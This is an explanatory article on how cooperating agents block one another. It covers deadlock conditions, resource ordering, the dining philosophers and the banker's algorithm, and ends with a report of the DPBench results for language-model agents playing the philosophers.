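# How cooperating agents block one another in shared environments, and how planned releases, orderings and commitments prevent it

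## How agents that share an environment get in one another's way

Robots in a warehouse, programs on one computer, cooks in one kitchen and language-model agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions such as editing a file or running a command) often work side by side on a single task. Each one's actions change the conditions in which the others act. Some of these changes help, but others obstruct, as when one agent keeps a tool that another needs, stands in a doorway, or clears away something another has just prepared. Even agents that share a goal can obstruct one another until work stops entirely.

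Two fields have long studied this problem. Operating-systems researchers encountered it when computers began to run many tasks at once and the tasks competed for disks, memory and files. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) surveys that early work, and programmers still use its vocabulary. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, encountered it when they moved from one agent to several. *Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems* (De Weerdt and Clement, 2009) classifies the resulting problems by how closely the agents' tasks depend on one another, how cooperative the agents are, and how well they can communicate. Even agents with a common goal may share every tool they use, and may have no way to communicate while they work.

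### Actions, plans and three blocks

A planner, meaning a program that searches for a plan, needs a description of the world that it can compute with. The usual one treats a state as the list of facts that hold at a given moment. An action is then three more lists. In the definition that Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, take as their baseline, an action α has preconditions pre(α), the facts that must hold before an agent can take it; add effects add(α), the facts it makes true; and delete effects del(α), the facts it makes false. An agent can take α in state S only if S contains every one of its preconditions, and the state afterwards is

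S′ = (S \ del(α)) ∪ add(α).

Applying an action removes from the state the facts it makes false, then adds the facts it makes true. A plan is an ordered set of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every goal fact. The order can be total, with one step after another, or partial, in which case some steps may go in any order. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the kinds of fact and the actions, and another gives the objects, initial state and goal of a particular problem. This idealised model assumes a finite world, actions that always have their stated effects, and complete knowledge of the current state.

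The standard toy case is the blocks world, in which a robot hand rearranges piles of blocks on a table, lifting one block at a time. A block is clear when nothing sits on it and no hand holds it. The hand has four actions, which *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes in full.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickup x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | the hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty |
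| putdown x | the hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| stack x on y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear |
| unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty |

Singh, Traum and Thomason (2024), in *TWOSTEP*, a paper on dividing one task between two agents, use a problem with three blocks. At the start b2 is on b3, b3 is on b1, b1 is on the table, b2 is clear and the hand is empty. The goal has two facts, b3 on b2 and b1 on b3, so the finished tower reads b1, b3, b2 from the top down. One agent needs six steps:

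1. unstack b2 from b3
2. putdown b2
3. unstack b3 from b1
4. stack b3 on b2
5. pickup b1
6. stack b1 on b3

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move (b2 from above b3 to below it, b3 from b1 to b2, and b1 off the table) and each move takes one action to lift the block and one to place it. Step 3 is possible only because step 1 clears b3 and step 2 empties the hand, and step 3 clears b1 for step 5. The paper's printed plan swaps b1 and b2, so it begins by unstacking b1 from b3, which is impossible because b1 is at the bottom of the pile.

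### Two agents, one state

A joint plan consists of all the agents' plans and the orderings between their steps. The later version of *TWOSTEP* (Bai, Singh and colleagues, 2024) represents it as one action for each agent at each time step. The plan's execution length is the number of time steps it takes when compatible steps run in parallel. In the earlier version, by Singh and colleagues, two steps are compatible if both succeed in either order.

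Some goals need more than one agent. Torreño and colleagues describe a factory whose raw material has to travel through two areas, with a different haulage firm confined to each. They use the term "group goal" only for goals like this, which no single agent can reach. By contrast, one hand can achieve the three-block goal alone, and a second hand can only save or waste time.

Planning for all the agents at once takes a lot of computation because the planner has to consider every combination of their actions. If two agents have ten possible actions each, there are a hundred combinations. Planning for each agent separately avoids this, but it also causes many of the conflicts between agents, because plans that work alone can fail when carried out together.

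Bai and colleagues separate environment facts, which all agents share, from agent facts, which each agent has for itself. For example, "the block is on the table" is an environment fact, and "my hand is empty" is an agent fact. The table above has only one hand in it, so "the hand is empty" doesn't need to name an owner. To put several agents into such a domain, Bai and colleagues had to name an agent in every action and every agent fact, so that one hand can be full while another is empty.

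Facts about agents and facts about the environment are less separate than they look. Pickup makes an agent fact true (this hand holds x), but it also deletes the environment facts that x is clear and on the table. Another hand can lift x or put something on it only if x is clear. In the formal model, then, holding a block amounts to removing facts that other agents need, and releasing it restores them. An agent's position is also a fact about that agent that affects others. In the simulated household that Bai and colleagues use, an agent's body takes up floor space as furniture does, so the set of places that everyone else can reach changes whenever it moves.

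A model can also leave out competition for a resource. In a tyre-changing domain that Bai and colleagues test, an agent can use a tool without holding it, so one agent cannot keep the tool from another by holding on to it. A planner will find no conflict over tools there, even if there would be one in a real garage.

### Four kinds of interference

A resource is anything an agent needs for a step and others may need too: a tool, a position, a file, a claimed task. An agent is blocked when it cannot take its next step because of what another agent holds, occupies or has changed. This can happen in four ways.

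An agent can block another by holding something the other needs, even after finishing its own job well. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one cook boils water and then stands holding the pot while another waits to add the potato slices.

An agent's own body can also be the obstacle, as when a cook stands in the only gap between the counters. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built grid kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*, one of which forces every cook through such a gap. Two cooks cannot enter the same square or pass through each other, and a cook who tries to do either stays in place.

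An agent may also undo a condition that another relies on, as when one cook turns off the burner under another's pan. In terms of the action model, a delete effect of one agent's step is a precondition of another agent's later step. De Weerdt and Clement trace the idea to Michael Georgeff, one of the first to work on combining separately made plans, who observed that a change to the world can satisfy another agent's conditions as easily as it can spoil them. This kind of interference need not make anyone wait, since the second cook may keep stirring for some time while the pan cools.

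Finally, agents can take steps in the wrong order, as when one cook drops the potato into the pot before the other has sliced it. Even a legal action can cause trouble. In the three-block problem, if b2 and b3 are both on the table and an agent stacks b1 on b3, one of the two goal facts becomes true. But b3 is no longer clear, so the agent has to take b1 off again before anyone can lift b3 onto b2. When a task permits several good orders, agents can also run into trouble by following different ones. In the salad recipe of Wang and colleagues, cooks can combine chopped lettuce and tomato and then plate them, or plate either one first and add the other. All three orders work, provided that everyone follows the same one.

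Wang and colleagues also compared two kinds of cook. One kind infers from the others' movements which part of the recipe each is pursuing. The other, "greedy" kind ignores everyone else and goes for whatever it can finish soonest. In a game that stops at 100 time steps, two inferring cooks took 35 steps on average and completed 98% of the sub-tasks, while two greedy cooks took 71 steps and completed 57%. Three greedy cooks were no faster, at 76 steps. Not all of the gap between the two kinds comes from blocking, since greedy cooks also duplicate work by chasing the same tomato.

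### Waiting, deadlock, livelock and starvation

Blocking is often harmless. If Ben needs the chopping board while Ana is using it, he waits until she finishes and then carries on. A good joint plan may include many such waits.

Suppose the kitchen has only one knife and one board, and each cook needs both. Ana has the knife and is waiting for the board, while Ben has the board and is waiting for the knife. Neither will put anything down before finishing. This is a deadlock, in which each agent in a set waits for something that only another agent in the set can provide.

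A wait-for graph shows the difference. It has a dot for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it is waiting for. In the harmless case, the only arrow runs from Ben to Ana. Ana isn't waiting for anyone, so she can finish, and the arrow disappears. In the deadlock, arrows run from Ana to Ben and from Ben to Ana. They form a loop, so each cook is in effect waiting for himself or herself.

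A deadlock need not involve everyone. A third cook who is washing lettuce has no arrow and keeps working, and Coffman and colleagues say the same of tasks that do not need the resources caught in the loop. However, O'Reilly's *Deadlock*, a chapter of the textbook *Concurrency: State Models and Java Programs*, uses the word only for a system in which no process can move.

In livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. Oracle's Java tutorial compares livelock to two people meeting in a corridor. Alphonse steps to his left to let Gaston pass, while Gaston steps to his right to let Alphonse pass. They still block each other, so both move back to the other side and block each other again. Attempts to escape deadlock can cause livelock. Course notes from the University of Virginia describe agents that detect a deadlock, back off, try again and end up in the same deadlock.

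Starvation occurs when one agent cannot make progress while the others do well. Oracle's example is a "greedy" thread (a strand of a running program) that keeps a shared object busy for long stretches, so that others seldom reach it. Starvation can also occur without greed. In a manuscript in the University of Texas at Austin archive, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra imagines diners at a round table who may eat only when neither neighbour is eating. If each of a diner's two neighbours always starts eating before the other leaves, the diner between them never eats, even though every request granted was reasonable. Dijkstra concluded that a rule which protects everybody from starvation must sometimes refuse a hungry person a free place.

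### The four conditions for deadlock

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani found that four conditions hold in every deadlock of this kind. They wrote about computing tasks, but the two cooks can illustrate the conditions.

- Mutual exclusion: agents claim exclusive control of the resources they need. Only one cook at a time can use the knife.
- Hold and wait: agents keep what they already have while they wait for more. Ana does not put the knife down while she waits for the board.
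- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from an agent that has not finished with it. Ben may not snatch the knife.
- Circular wait: there is a closed chain of agents in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

Neither cook has asked for more than the kitchen has, and either could finish alone. They deadlock because of the order in which they picked up the knife and the board. Coffman and colleagues show this with a diagram that they credit to Dijkstra. Applied to the cooks, it plots Ana's progress along one axis and Ben's along the other. Their joint progress is a path that can only move right or up, since nobody can take back work already done. The path cannot cross the areas where both would be using the knife or both the board. Next to those areas is a region that the path can enter but never leave, and it enters when Ana has the knife and Ben has the board.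 Deadlock is then certain before anyone notices, and both may still be busy, Ana peeling and Ben laying out carrots.

The four conditions are necessary for deadlock, and most prevention methods work by removing one of them. They are not sufficient in general, although teaching materials often say they are. The O'Reilly chapter calls them "necessary and sufficient", and lecture notes from NYU add that the list is "if and only if". UC Davis' *Four Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Deadlock* makes the claim in its title, but its text says only that a cycle means deadlock could occur. The error comes partly from Coffman and colleagues, who wrote that the existence of the conditions "effectively defines a state of deadlock". Their detailed result is that, when the first three conditions hold, a loop is both necessary and sufficient if there is only one unit of each resource, but only necessary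 if some resources have several interchangeable units. The University of Illinois Chicago's course notes, *Deadlocks*, state the same rule.

When a resource has more than one copy, agents can wait for each other in a loop without being deadlocked. Suppose a kitchen has two knives and one board. Ana holds one knife and waits for the board, while Ben holds the board and waits for either knife. A third cook, Cleo, is slicing bread with the other knife and needs nothing more. All four necessary conditions for deadlock are met, and Ana and Ben form a loop. But when Cleo finishes, Ben can take her knife, do his chopping and give up the board to Ana. Ben's wait ends as soon as either Ana or Cleo puts down a knife. For cases like this, Coffman and colleagues give a test that does not depend on loops. It assumes that every agent whose outstanding requests can be met from the free resources finishes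 and returns what it holds. The test repeats this step with the enlarged stock until no more agents can finish, and any agents left over are in deadlock.

The conditions for deadlock apply to floor space as well as to tools. Coffman and colleagues draw four streams of cars around a square, with a car at each corner standing in the space that the next car needs. Each car is a task, and each space is a resource with a single unit. Two cars cannot share a space, and a car can give up its space only by moving into the next one, so "mutual exclusion" and "hold and wait" apply to any agent that takes up space. Moving agents can still break one of the other two conditions, either by having an agent back up or by routing traffic so that no loop forms.

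## Preventing deadlock with fixed orders and advance claims

Prevention means making one of the four conditions for deadlock impossible. Coffman and colleagues distinguish it from two looser approaches. In avoidance, the conditions may hold, but a controller uses some knowledge of the agents' future needs to check each request and postpone any that could lead to deadlock. In detection and recovery, agents take resources freely, and a controller breaks up any deadlocks that result.

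Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, illustrates the three approaches with warehouse aisles too narrow for two robots to pass. The designer can make every aisle one-way (prevention), control each aisle with a traffic light that admits one robot at a time (avoidance), or let robots meet head-on and then make one back out (detection and recovery). One-way aisles need no controller, but robots cannot use any aisle that runs the wrong way for them.

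### Removing one condition at a time

Mutual exclusion is the hardest condition to remove. Two cooks can't cut with the same knife at once, and Coffman and colleagues point out that tasks can share a file only while nobody is changing it. Programs can sometimes update small pieces of data without exclusive control. The textbook chapter *Common Concurrency Problems* (Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) describes compare-and-swap, a hardware instruction that writes a new value only if the current value matches the one the program last read. To add one to a counter, a program reads the value, adds one and tries to write the result. If another program has changed the counter in the meantime, the write fails and the program starts again. No program holds the counter, so none has to wait for another to release it, although livelock is still possible.

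Coffman and colleagues credit the remedies for the other three conditions to J. W. Havender, who described in 1968 how IBM's OS/360 operating system dealt with deadlock.

Agents can avoid hold and wait if each one requests everything it needs at once and receives all of it or nothing. If Ana asks for the knife and the board together, she can't hold one while waiting for the other. The drawback is that resources sit idle. If she needs the oven only for the last ten minutes of a three-hour recipe, nobody else can use it for three hours. She also has to know at the start what she will need. The Arpaci-Dusseaus stress how hard this is in software, where a routine often calls other routines that take their own locks. A lock is a marker that gives one agent exclusive use of a resource until the agent releases it.

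To remove the "no preemption" condition, an agent that is refused a resource must give up what it holds and later ask for the whole set again. If Ben has the board and can't get the knife, he puts the board back. According to Coffman and colleagues, this is convenient only when the resource's state is easy to save and restore. Ben loses little by putting down a board, but he can't take a half-baked soufflé out of the oven and finish it later.

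A controller can also take the resource away, which is called preemption. Operating systems do this with the processor because they only have to save a few values and the program's place in its instructions before switching to another program. Taking away a magnetic tape takes much more effort, and where preemption destroys finished work, Coffman and colleagues say its cost may be "effectively infinite".

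The Arpaci-Dusseaus suggest having agents that back off voluntarily wait a random time before each new attempt, which makes livelock less likely. They also warn that a program that backs off has to clean up whatever else it has acquired.

### Taking resources in one global order

The last condition, circular wait, disappears if designers number all the resources and agents take them only in increasing order. Suppose the knife is 1, the board is 2, and Ana and Ben each need both. Ana takes the knife. Ben also has to start with the knife, so he waits for it without holding the board, which stays free for Ana.

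The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a loop of waiting agents A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ exists, in which each agent waits for something that the next one holds, and Aₙ waits for something that A₁ holds. Let rᵢ be the number of the resource that Aᵢ holds and the agent before it wants. Then A₁ holds r₁ and wants r₂, so by the rule r₁ < r₂. The same goes for every agent in the chain, and since Aₙ holds rₙ and wants r₁, also rₙ < r₁. Altogether

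r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ < r₁,

which would make r₁ smaller than itself. So no such loop exists.

Dijkstra's *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem* gives a variant that excludes starvation as well as deadlock, as long as agents finish with the resources they get and no waiting agent is passed over forever. If an agent waits forever for resource p, the holder of p must be waiting forever for some resource q with a higher number, the holder of q for a higher one still, and so on. The numbers eventually run out, so no agent can wait forever.

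When some resources have interchangeable copies, Coffman and colleagues apply the order to types. An agent that has taken one type may then ask only for types later in the order. A cook who needs two pans therefore has to ask for both at once. Otherwise, two cooks could each take one pan and wait for the other's.

The Arpaci-Dusseaus say that taking resources in a fixed order is probably the most practical way to prevent deadlock, and *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) reports that programmers use it heavily. But a fixed order can make agents hold resources before they need them. If the knife comes before the board in the order, a cook who needs the board now and the knife in an hour has to take the knife first and leave it unused. Dijkstra thought the method ugly because the numbering of resources is arbitrary, and he accepted it only where agents use the resources so briefly that waits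 are rare and short.

An order also works only if everyone follows it, which takes care in large programs. The Linux code that maps files into memory opens with a comment listing ten groups of lock orderings. Sometimes programmers can't see that an order matters. In Java, adding the contents of list v2 to list v1 locks both lists. If one thread adds v2 to v1 while another adds v1 to v2, they may take the two locks in opposite orders and deadlock, although neither caller's code mentions a lock. The Arpaci-Dusseaus recommend taking such locks in order of their memory addresses, so that every thread uses the same order.

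OS/360 had a similar gap. The component that started each step of a job acquired storage, devices and data sets in a fixed order, which prevented some deadlocks between job steps. But Coffman and colleagues note that programs could create a circular wait through the system's queueing commands.

### The dining philosophers

The best-known example in this field comes from Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*. Five philosophers, each with a place at a round table, alternate between thinking and eating. They eat a kind of spaghetti that requires two forks. There is only one fork between each pair of neighbours, so neighbours can never eat at the same time.

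Suppose every philosopher takes the left fork first, then the right fork, eats, and puts both back. This can work for a long time. But if all five get hungry at once, each takes the left fork and then waits for the right one, which a neighbour is already holding as their own left fork. The wait-for graph is a loop of five, and nobody eats again. If only four were hungry, they couldn't get stuck this way, because the fifth philosopher's left fork would still be on the table.

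The usual fix is to have one philosopher take the right fork first, which makes everyone follow a single global order. Suppose the philosophers are numbered 0 to 4 and the fork on each one's left has the same number. When all of them take the left fork first, philosopher 0 takes fork 0 and then fork 1, philosopher 1 takes fork 1 and then fork 2, and so on in increasing order, except that philosopher 4 takes fork 4 and then fork 0. If philosopher 4 takes fork 0 first instead, all five take their forks in increasing order and the proof above applies.

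Philosophers 4 and 0 now both reach first for fork 0, and whoever loses waits without a fork. That leaves five forks for four philosophers, as *Is Parallel Programming Hard* puts it. Even if those four each hold one fork, fork 4 is still free, and philosopher 3 needs only that one to start eating. The method works for a table of any size, and *A Pattern-based deadlock-freedom analysis strategy for concurrent systems* (2022) models the general case with one "asymmetric" philosopher among N. *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models in the philosophers' place, lists both the fixed order and the single reversed philosopher as sufficient to prevent deadlock.

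*Dining Philosophers, Leader Election and Ring Size problems, in the quantum setting* (2017) explains why a solution requires some difference between the philosophers. If identical philosophers with no central coordinator start in the same state and follow the same fixed rule, they are all in the same state again after each round. Either all of them eat at once, which is impossible because there aren't enough forks, or none does. Random choices can create the difference. Each philosopher can toss a coin to decide which fork to take first, put it back if the other is missing, and toss again.

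A global order doesn't make good use of the forks. While philosopher 3 eats, philosophers 0, 1 and 2 may each be holding one fork and waiting for another held by the next philosopher. Only one philosopher is then eating, though five forks are enough for two.

Dijkstra's own solution avoids this by never letting anyone hold just one fork. A hungry philosopher starts to eat only when neither neighbour is eating, and a philosopher who finishes checks whether either neighbour can now start. This prevents deadlock but not starvation, so Dijkstra suggested adding a "very hungry" state. In *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, he found a neater rule. Philosophers who become hungry give way to any neighbours who are already hungry or eating. They defer only to those who became hungry before them, so the deferring can't form a loop.

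Chandy and Misra (1984), in *The Drinking Philosophers Problem*, wanted a solution in which everyone follows the same rules, nobody has permanent priority, and everyone who is hungry eventually eats. In their scheme, each fork is either clean or dirty, and eating makes both forks dirty. Hungry philosophers ask their neighbours for the forks they lack. A neighbour who is eating finishes first. A neighbour who is not eating must clean and hand over a dirty fork, but may keep a clean one until after the next meal. So philosophers who have eaten give way to those who haven't, while those still waiting keep the forks they have collected.

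To show that this can't deadlock, Chandy and Misra draw an arrow between each pair of neighbours, pointing away from the one who has precedence. A philosopher has precedence over a neighbour if the philosopher holds their shared fork and it is clean, or if the neighbour holds it and it is dirty. (A fork in transit counts for the philosopher about to receive it.) The arrows change only when someone eats, and then all of that philosopher's arrows point inwards. No loop can pass through a philosopher with no outgoing arrows, so if there are no loops at the start, none ever appears. Without loops, some philosopher always has no incoming arrows. That philosopher has precedence over every neighbour and can eat, and then every neighbour has precedence in turn. With three agents in the order p, q, r and constant conflict, the order becomes q, r, p after p's turn, and r, p, q after q's.

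The necessary difference between philosophers comes from how the forks are placed at the start. All the forks start dirty, and their placement must not create a loop of arrows. At a round table, this means that at least one philosopher starts with two forks and at least one with none.

The "drinking" version covers agents whose needs vary. Neighbouring philosophers share bottles, and each may want different bottles each time. Two neighbours can drink at once if they want different bottles. If they want the same one, the forks, now used only to settle disputes, determine who goes first.

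### The banker's algorithm

Dijkstra's other main contribution lets agents take resources in any order, provided each agent states in advance the most it could ever need. He described the method in Dutch in 1964 and in English in *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965).

His example is a computer with 100 pages of storage and two programs, which may need up to 80 and 60 pages. The simplest safe policy is to run programs together only if their maximum needs fit into the store, so these two would have to run one after the other. Dijkstra thought this unnecessarily strict. Suppose both are running, the first with 40 pages and the second with 20. The remaining 40 pages are enough for either to finish, since each may need at most 40 more. Now both request one more page. If the system grants both requests, 38 pages are left and each program may still need 39, so a deadlock is possible even though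 more than a third of the store is empty. If it grants only the first program's request, the 39 pages left are enough for that program to finish and return everything. The second program therefore has to wait for its page.

Dijkstra compares the system to a banker who lends out a fixed capital, one coin at a time. Customers state their maximum claim in advance. They may have to wait for a coin, but they can be sure of getting it eventually. In return they promise to keep going with their business and to repay everything at the end. A customer's further claim is the maximum claim minus the current loan. Before the banker grants a request, he checks what would follow:

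1. Suppose that he has granted the request, and work out how much cash is left.
2. Look for a customer whose further claim is no larger than the cash.
3. Suppose that this customer borrows the rest, finishes and repays the whole loan, and add the loan to the cash.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining customers.

If every customer can finish, the state is safe and the banker grants the request. If he reaches a point where nobody left can finish, the state is unsafe and the customer has to wait. In symbols, a state is safe if the customers can be put in some order p₀, p₁, p₂, … such that for every i

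further claim(pᵢ) ≤ cash + loan(p₀) + … + loan(pᵢ₋₁).

For example, a kitchen has four identical pans. Ana and Ben may each need up to three, and Cleo up to two. Each has one now, so one is free.

| | Ana holds / may still ask for | Ben holds / may still ask for | Cleo holds / may still ask for | Free pans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| If Cleo gets the last pan | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 0 |
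| If Ana gets the last pan | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 |

Giving the last pan to Cleo is safe. She then has everything she could need, so she finishes and returns two pans. Ana can take both, finish and return three, and Ben can finish after her. Giving the last pan to Ana is unsafe, because no pans are left and every cook may still ask for at least one more, so no cook qualifies in step 2. If Ana asks for the last pan, she has to wait, even though nobody is using it.

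An unsafe state is not yet a deadlock, since Ana might manage with two pans and return both. The banker refuses the request because he can't count on that. Coffman and colleagues call this a weakness of using only maximum claims, because "false threats" of deadlock leave resources unused. Even a safe choice can leave little room. After Cleo gets the last pan, Ana and Ben can get no more until someone returns one.

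Dijkstra (1982) proves in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm* that if the banker fails once to find an order in which all customers can finish, the state is unsafe and he need not try other orders. A failed attempt leaves a group of customers who may each still borrow more than the cash on hand plus everything the other customers will repay. If everyone in this group needs to borrow up to their maximum before repaying anything, none of them can finish, whatever order the banker chooses.

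He can often stop earlier. If the state was safe before the request, he only needs to check until he finds that the customer who made it can finish. Once that customer has repaid everything, the others are at least as well off as they were before the request. Dijkstra credits this shortcut to L. Zwanenburg. In the kitchen, the check on Cleo's request ends once Cleo can finish.

The banker's algorithm is an early form of planning based on declared needs. Before each grant, it checks that at least one schedule would let every task finish, although the tasks don't have to follow that schedule. Coffman and colleagues also describe a more detailed model, in which each task lists the resources it needs at every step. A controller can then tell exactly when a grant would make deadlock unavoidable, but the search takes longer and tasks have to reveal much more. With less information, a scheduler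 can simply avoid running certain tasks at the same time. In an example from the Arpaci-Dusseaus, two threads each need locks L1 and L2, and a third needs only L2, so the scheduler only has to keep the first two from running at the same time. If the third needs both locks as well, all three have to run one after another, and the work takes much longer.

### Detecting a deadlock and recovering

When deadlocks are rare, letting them happen and then detecting them can take less work than preventing them. If every resource has a single copy, the controller keeps the wait-for graph up to date and looks for loops. If there are several copies, it uses the test from the previous section, which resembles the banker's test but counts only what agents are asking for now, not everything they might still ask for. If Ana has the last pan and nobody has asked for another, a detector finds nothing wrong.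 It finds a deadlock only once all three cooks are waiting.

Recovering from a deadlock always disrupts some work. The controller can abort every agent in the deadlock at once, or one at a time until the rest can move. Coffman and colleagues also describe a method that assigns a penalty to taking away each type of resource, then searches for the set to remove with the lowest total penalty. Many database systems run a detector at intervals and restart when it finds a loop, according to the Arpaci-Dusseaus. Dijkstra ruled out recovery for his storage problem because he would not accept a system that might kill a program halfway and waste the computing time already spent on it.

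The policy that takes the least effort is to ignore deadlock, which programmers call the ostrich algorithm. Müller gives the example of a warehouse that leaves stuck vehicles to the maintenance team. The Arpaci-Dusseaus think it is reasonable to reboot a computer that freezes once a year, but not one that is flying a space shuttle.

### What these methods assume

Asking for everything at once and the banker's algorithm both require agents to know their needs in advance. A global order requires less advance knowledge, but an agent that discovers halfway that it needs a lower-numbered resource has to release what it holds and start again. Cooks often don't know whether they will need the sieve until they see lumps in the sauce. Müller says that real systems often can't predict maximum requests and that the number of processes keeps changing. Agents can declare more than they expect to need,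 to be safe, but larger claims can cause more waiting. If Cleo had declared three pans instead of two, the banker would not have lent her even her first pan once Ana and Ben had one each, because nobody could have been sure of finishing.

The agents also have to follow the rules. One cook who takes the board before the knife, or who borrows more than the declared maximum, can bring back the deadlock for everyone. A cook who never finishes can do the same, because the banker's guarantee depends on customers returning what they borrow.

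Finally, resources have to be things a designer can list and number. This is easy for forks and pages of storage but awkward for floor space. A robot keeps its current square until it has the next one, so if it could only move to higher-numbered squares, it could never return the way it came. One-way aisles keep robots from meeting head-on, but they don't rule out circular waiting. In Coffman and colleagues' example, four cars block one another around a square while all following one-way traffic. Müller concludes that the banker's algorithm can't be applied directly to robots finding their way through a warehouse, because they take up space as they move and their conflicts are local.

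Even where all these assumptions hold, the methods prevent only deadlock, which is one kind of interference. The Arpaci-Dusseaus report a study by Shan Lu and colleagues of 105 concurrency bugs in four large open-source programs, including the MySQL database and the Mozilla web browser. Deadlock caused 31 of them. Almost all of the other 74 arose because one thread interfered in the middle of another's steps or because two steps happened in the wrong order.

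## Language-model agents reaching for the same resources at once

The methods so far depend on a rule that a designer wrote beforehand, but groups of language-model agents often work without one. Each agent reads a description of its situation, reasons about it in text and picks an action while the others do the same. DPBench, released in February 2026 and later revised, tests such agents on the dining philosophers problem to see whether reasoning alone keeps them out of deadlock.

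### The game in DPBench

Every philosopher is a separate copy of the same model. Its instructions describe the table and forks and tell it to avoid deadlock, get as many meals as possible for the group and share them fairly. On each turn it learns how many meals it has eaten, what it is holding and whether the forks on its left and right are free. It replies with brief reasoning and one of four actions: grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release, or wait. A philosopher who has eaten puts both forks back automatically, so nobody can block a neighbour by keeping a fork after a meal.

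In one mode the philosophers take turns, and each sees the result of earlier moves. In the other they all choose at once, so if two neighbours grab the same fork, the program has to decide who gets it. This tie-break has no effect on the best-known deadlock, in which all five reach left, because each wants a different fork.

The researchers count a game as deadlocked when every philosopher holds one fork and waits for the other. They also count games that time out. For each model they report the share of deadlocked games, with a 95% confidence interval, and the number of meals the whole table ate per time step. The confidence intervals are wide because they ran only 20 or 30 games per model. The figures below are for five philosophers who cannot send messages.

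| Player | Deadlocks, all acting at once | Meals per step | Deadlocks, taking turns | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2 to 46.9) | 0.446 | 0% (0 to 16.1) | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2 to 74.2) | 0.455 | 60.0% (38.7 to 78.1) | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1 to 85.5) | 0.437 | 25.0% (11.2 to 46.9) | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1 to 88.2) | 0.271 | 0% (0 to 11.4) | 0.093 |
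| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4 to 96.5) | 0.146 | 0% (0 to 11.4) | 0.057 |
| Random choice of action | 13.3% (5.3 to 29.7) | 0.303 | 0% (0 to 11.4) | 0.048 |

When everyone acted at once, the random player had the fewest deadlocks. Four of the five models clearly had more, but GPT-5.2 may not have, since its interval overlaps the random player's. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each got about 50% more meals per step than the random player.

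### Why a shared habit is dangerous

Grabbing the left fork when it is free is sensible for one philosopher, but it fails when everyone does it at once. If each of five philosophers tosses a coin to choose between left and right, the chance that all five choose the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. If each goes left nine times out of ten, the chance that all five go left is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they always go left, it is 100%. The more predictable the agents are, the more likely they are to get stuck, even though their reasoning is no worse. DPBench calls this convergent reasoning.

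Like identical philosophers following one fixed rule, agents that share a policy and see the same things need something to set them apart. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) reports that without randomness, such agents provably miss the best payoff in games where they have to choose differently. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) adds that a shared policy is harmless if it is random and the agents draw from it independently. The problem arises when agents use similar deterministic reasoning about the same history.

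*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found in around 53,000 simulated games that two copies of a model tend to settle on the same action, which helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to act differently.

Whether a shared habit can cause deadlock also depends on how it is worded. "Take your left fork first" sends each philosopher to a different fork, so they can all end up holding one fork and waiting in a circle for the next. "Take the lowest-numbered fork first" is also a shared habit, but it is safe because everyone follows the same global order, which rules out circular waiting.

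### What stopped the deadlocks

The researchers then varied the game for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with everyone acting at once.

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% (74.4 to 96.5) | 0.146 |
| Instructions give the rules but no goals | 100% (83.9 to 100) | 0 |
| Agents remember the last five steps | 90.0% (69.9 to 97.2) | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% (70.3 to 94.7) | 0.141 |
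| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% (0 to 16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5.0% (0.9 to 23.6) | 0.532 |
| Instructions to predict the neighbours' moves | 5.0% (0.9 to 23.6) | 0.585 |
| Instructions to delay at varying times | 0% (0 to 16.1) | 0.275 |
| Instructions that fix the grabbing order | 0% (0 to 16.1) | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% (3.5 to 25.6) | 1.111 |

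The timing of the messages explains these results. With a single round, a philosopher writes its message in the same reply as its action, so its neighbours can't read it until they have acted too. With three rounds, the philosophers exchange plans and can revise them before anyone picks up a fork. The first version of DPBench concluded that communication does not solve the problem and can make it worse, partly because agents did not do what they had said they would. The later results limit that conclusion to a single round.

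One round of messages can be enough for agents to coordinate if the messages differ. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* describes a scheme in which each agent broadcasts a random string of bits. Long strings are likely to all be different, and any fixed sorting rule then puts the agents in an order. Identical agents that announce their plans instead are likely to announce the same plan.

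The instructions to predict the neighbours' moves worked better than one might expect. The DPBench prompt also advised philosophers to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, which may account for much of the effect. With prediction alone, agents that model their neighbours as copies of themselves should all reach the same prediction and the same response. *Theory of Scene* (2026) similarly objects that predicting an identical agent only gives back the predictor's own uncertainty about which option to choose.

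The delay prompt told agents to sometimes wait a turn or two, especially early on, and to act if they had waited a long time. It prevented deadlock in all 20 games, but the agents avoided collisions largely by doing less, and together they ate slightly less than under random play.

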